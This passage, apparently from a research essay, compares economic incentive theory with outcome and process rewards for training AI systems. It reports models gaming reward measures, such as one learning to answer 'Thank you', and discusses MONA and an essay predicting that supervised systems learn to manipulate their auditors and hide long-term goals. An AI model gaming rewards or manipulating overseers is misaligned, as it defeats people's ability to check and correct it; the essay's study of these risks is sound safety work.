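b = B₁ − B₂·d

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of the same effort on the unmeasured skills, and d is how much unmeasured effort the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If both kinds of effort are equally valuable and d is 0.6, the best slope is 0.4, however accurate the test is. If d is greater than 1, the best slope is negative.

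In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work is worthless. The contractor is willing to put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. Any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all of that effort into speed, so a fixed wage is best even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

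A policy that starts from scratch has no useful habits, and it learns nothing from a fixed reward. A pre-trained language model may be closer to the contractor because it already has useful habits that nobody is measuring, such as writing readable code. Heavy training on one measure could weaken them.

Multitasking can be an argument against either outcome or process rewards. A test suite that checks only whether a program runs doesn't measure whether anyone can maintain it, and a process reward for clear code could fill that gap. But a process reward for sound steps can fail to measure whether the model ever reaches a solution, as when Cheng and colleagues' model learned to answer "Thank you".

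The break-even rule needs a small change to allow for this, because so far it has treated the outcome reward as unbiased. If the outcome reward has a squared bias of its own, the rule becomes

B < (V − V′)/(process bias² − outcome bias²)

as long as the process reward is the more biased of the two. In the earlier example, an outcome bias² of 0.05 doubles the break-even point to 1,600 episodes. If the outcome bias² is 0.1 or more, the less noisy process reward gives the closer estimate at every batch size, and more compute never reverses this.

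Weak incentives don't prove that risk is the reason for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if a worker can waste effort manipulating the measure, the best slope can be the same as with a noisy measure and a risk-averse worker.

### What pay contracts show about risk

If employers weaken incentives mainly to protect workers from risk, pay should depend less on results in riskier settings. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected studies that tested this prediction. The table shows how many studies reached each finding.

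| Setting | Weaker incentives with more risk | Stronger incentives with more risk | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Prendergast's explanation is that employers in uncertain settings often don't know what the worker should be doing. A construction company with long experience in Canada can tell its project manager there what to do and check that the manager does it. In Armenia, where the company knows little about local business, it leaves the decisions to the manager and bases pay on the project's profit.

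In the model behind this explanation, nobody minds risk. The worker can do one of several tasks and knows which would pay off best, while the employer knows only the odds. With two tasks whose payoffs follow the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, choosing the better one gains σ/√π on average. If measuring output costs 1 more than watching effort, and we ignore the worker's slight preference for one task over another, paying for output is worthwhile when σ is above about 1.77. With three tasks, the threshold falls to about 1.18 because the worker's knowledge is worth more.

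This reasoning applies to learners better than the argument from risk does. Step grades work best when the designer knows what a good step looks like, and outcome rewards leave room for methods the designer hasn't thought of. The main difference is that Prendergast's worker already knows the best task, whereas a learner has to discover it through noisy episodes. Prendergast also notes that the pattern can reverse if results are easier to fake in uncertain settings, for instance because Armenian accounts follow unfamiliar rules.

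The field studies can't rule out that risk matters, since riskier jobs differ in other ways too. Laboratory experiments give the standard theory more support. *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2019) reported that participants acting as employers raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay when output was a noisier sign of effort. They lowered performance pay by only about 8%, and the workers unexpectedly produced more despite the weaker incentives.

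*Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) removed most other influences. The study asked 237 people for the lowest fixed pay at which they would accept various contracts, and a computer chose the best level of effort for them. On average, people asked for more fixed pay when the random shocks to output were larger, under every combination of settings. Individual choices were less consistent, with about 50% asking for more, 31% for the same and 20% for less. Even when people's choices showed a liking for risk, 60% asked for more. Standard theory doesn't predict this, but a theory in which people overweight small probabilities can explain it.

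Other experiments had mixed results. In *Reference Points and the Tradeoff between Risk and Incentives* (2021), more risk-averse people chose contracts that paid less per unit of output, as the theory predicts. When risk increased, however, risk-averse people with low productivity chose to be paid more per unit. In Butschek's field experiment, an online platform replaced part of its freelancers' sales commission with a fixed payment per order. Performance fell among freelancers with little intrinsic motivation and rose among those with a lot, but there was no sign that the effect depended on risk aversion.

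Risk seems to affect which contracts people will accept, but it explains only part of how employers pay them. Employers often have reasons other than risk for the weak incentives found in many jobs, so a designer who copied those incentives would often not be copying a response to risk.

### Supervising the method when results are not enough

Some arguments for rewarding steps are unrelated to noise. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organization that worked on AI for reasoning, gives two reasons to supervise how an AI system works instead of what it achieves. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over several decades, results come too late to train on. Where results are available, a capable system may learn to game the measure.

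The essay compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Before the telescope reached space, engineers had good reason to expect it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Ought proposes dividing long tasks into short ones that people can judge in the same way. A system reviewing medical research, for example, could find relevant studies, check whether each was a randomized trial, look for signs of bias and combine those that passed. People could demonstrate or grade each step without waiting to see whether the final advice helped anyone.

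Both arguments hold however many episodes the system runs. Averaging over a million attempts makes a flawed measure of success more precise but doesn't correct the flaw, and it can't produce results that won't exist for decades. The number of episodes is also irrelevant when the method matters in itself. If a designer wants a debt-collection agent to recover money without threatening anyone, avoiding threats is part of the goal, and rewarding it makes the overall reward more accurate.

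Ought concedes that training a whole system on results can almost always improve its score on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole performed much better than the more structured ones they replaced. The case for supervising the process is therefore that it is worth some loss of performance, or that the available scores don't capture what people want.

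*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a training method to address the concern about gaming. The learner receives two rewards for each action: the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training never credits an action with what happens later, which removes the incentive to work towards an undeserved reward, as Uesato and colleagues argued. The learner can still find single actions that fool the overseer, which the paper describes as an easier problem.

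The paper describes the overseer's approval as a kind of reward shaping. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even if that policy cheats, whereas *MONA* is meant to change which policy does best, so that cheating over several steps no longer gives an advantage.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay about the same idea, supports part of this case. If training never rewards a system for the real-world consequences of its actions, it won't directly reinforce habits like acquiring money or influence. But the essay predicts that such a system would still learn to persuade its auditors, first through clear explanations and later through subtle manipulation. The system could also develop long-term goals, because predicting what an auditor will approve requires beliefs about the future. Those goals might go unnoticed until the system had a chance to act on them.

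The essay's other objection is that rewarding inputs would make a system perform worse. It compares the system to an employee who cares only about how the next email would look to the boss before anyone sends it, and not about whether the email gets a reply or the project succeeds. The essay argues that this handicap might be small or nonexistent for the systems of its time, which were poor at learning from their mistakes, but would become very large for more capable ones. Ought expects a smaller loss, provided that people become good at dividing long tasks into steps they can judge. The loss is likely to be greatest on tasks like the Armenian construction project, where the supervisor doesn't know in advance what good work looks like.
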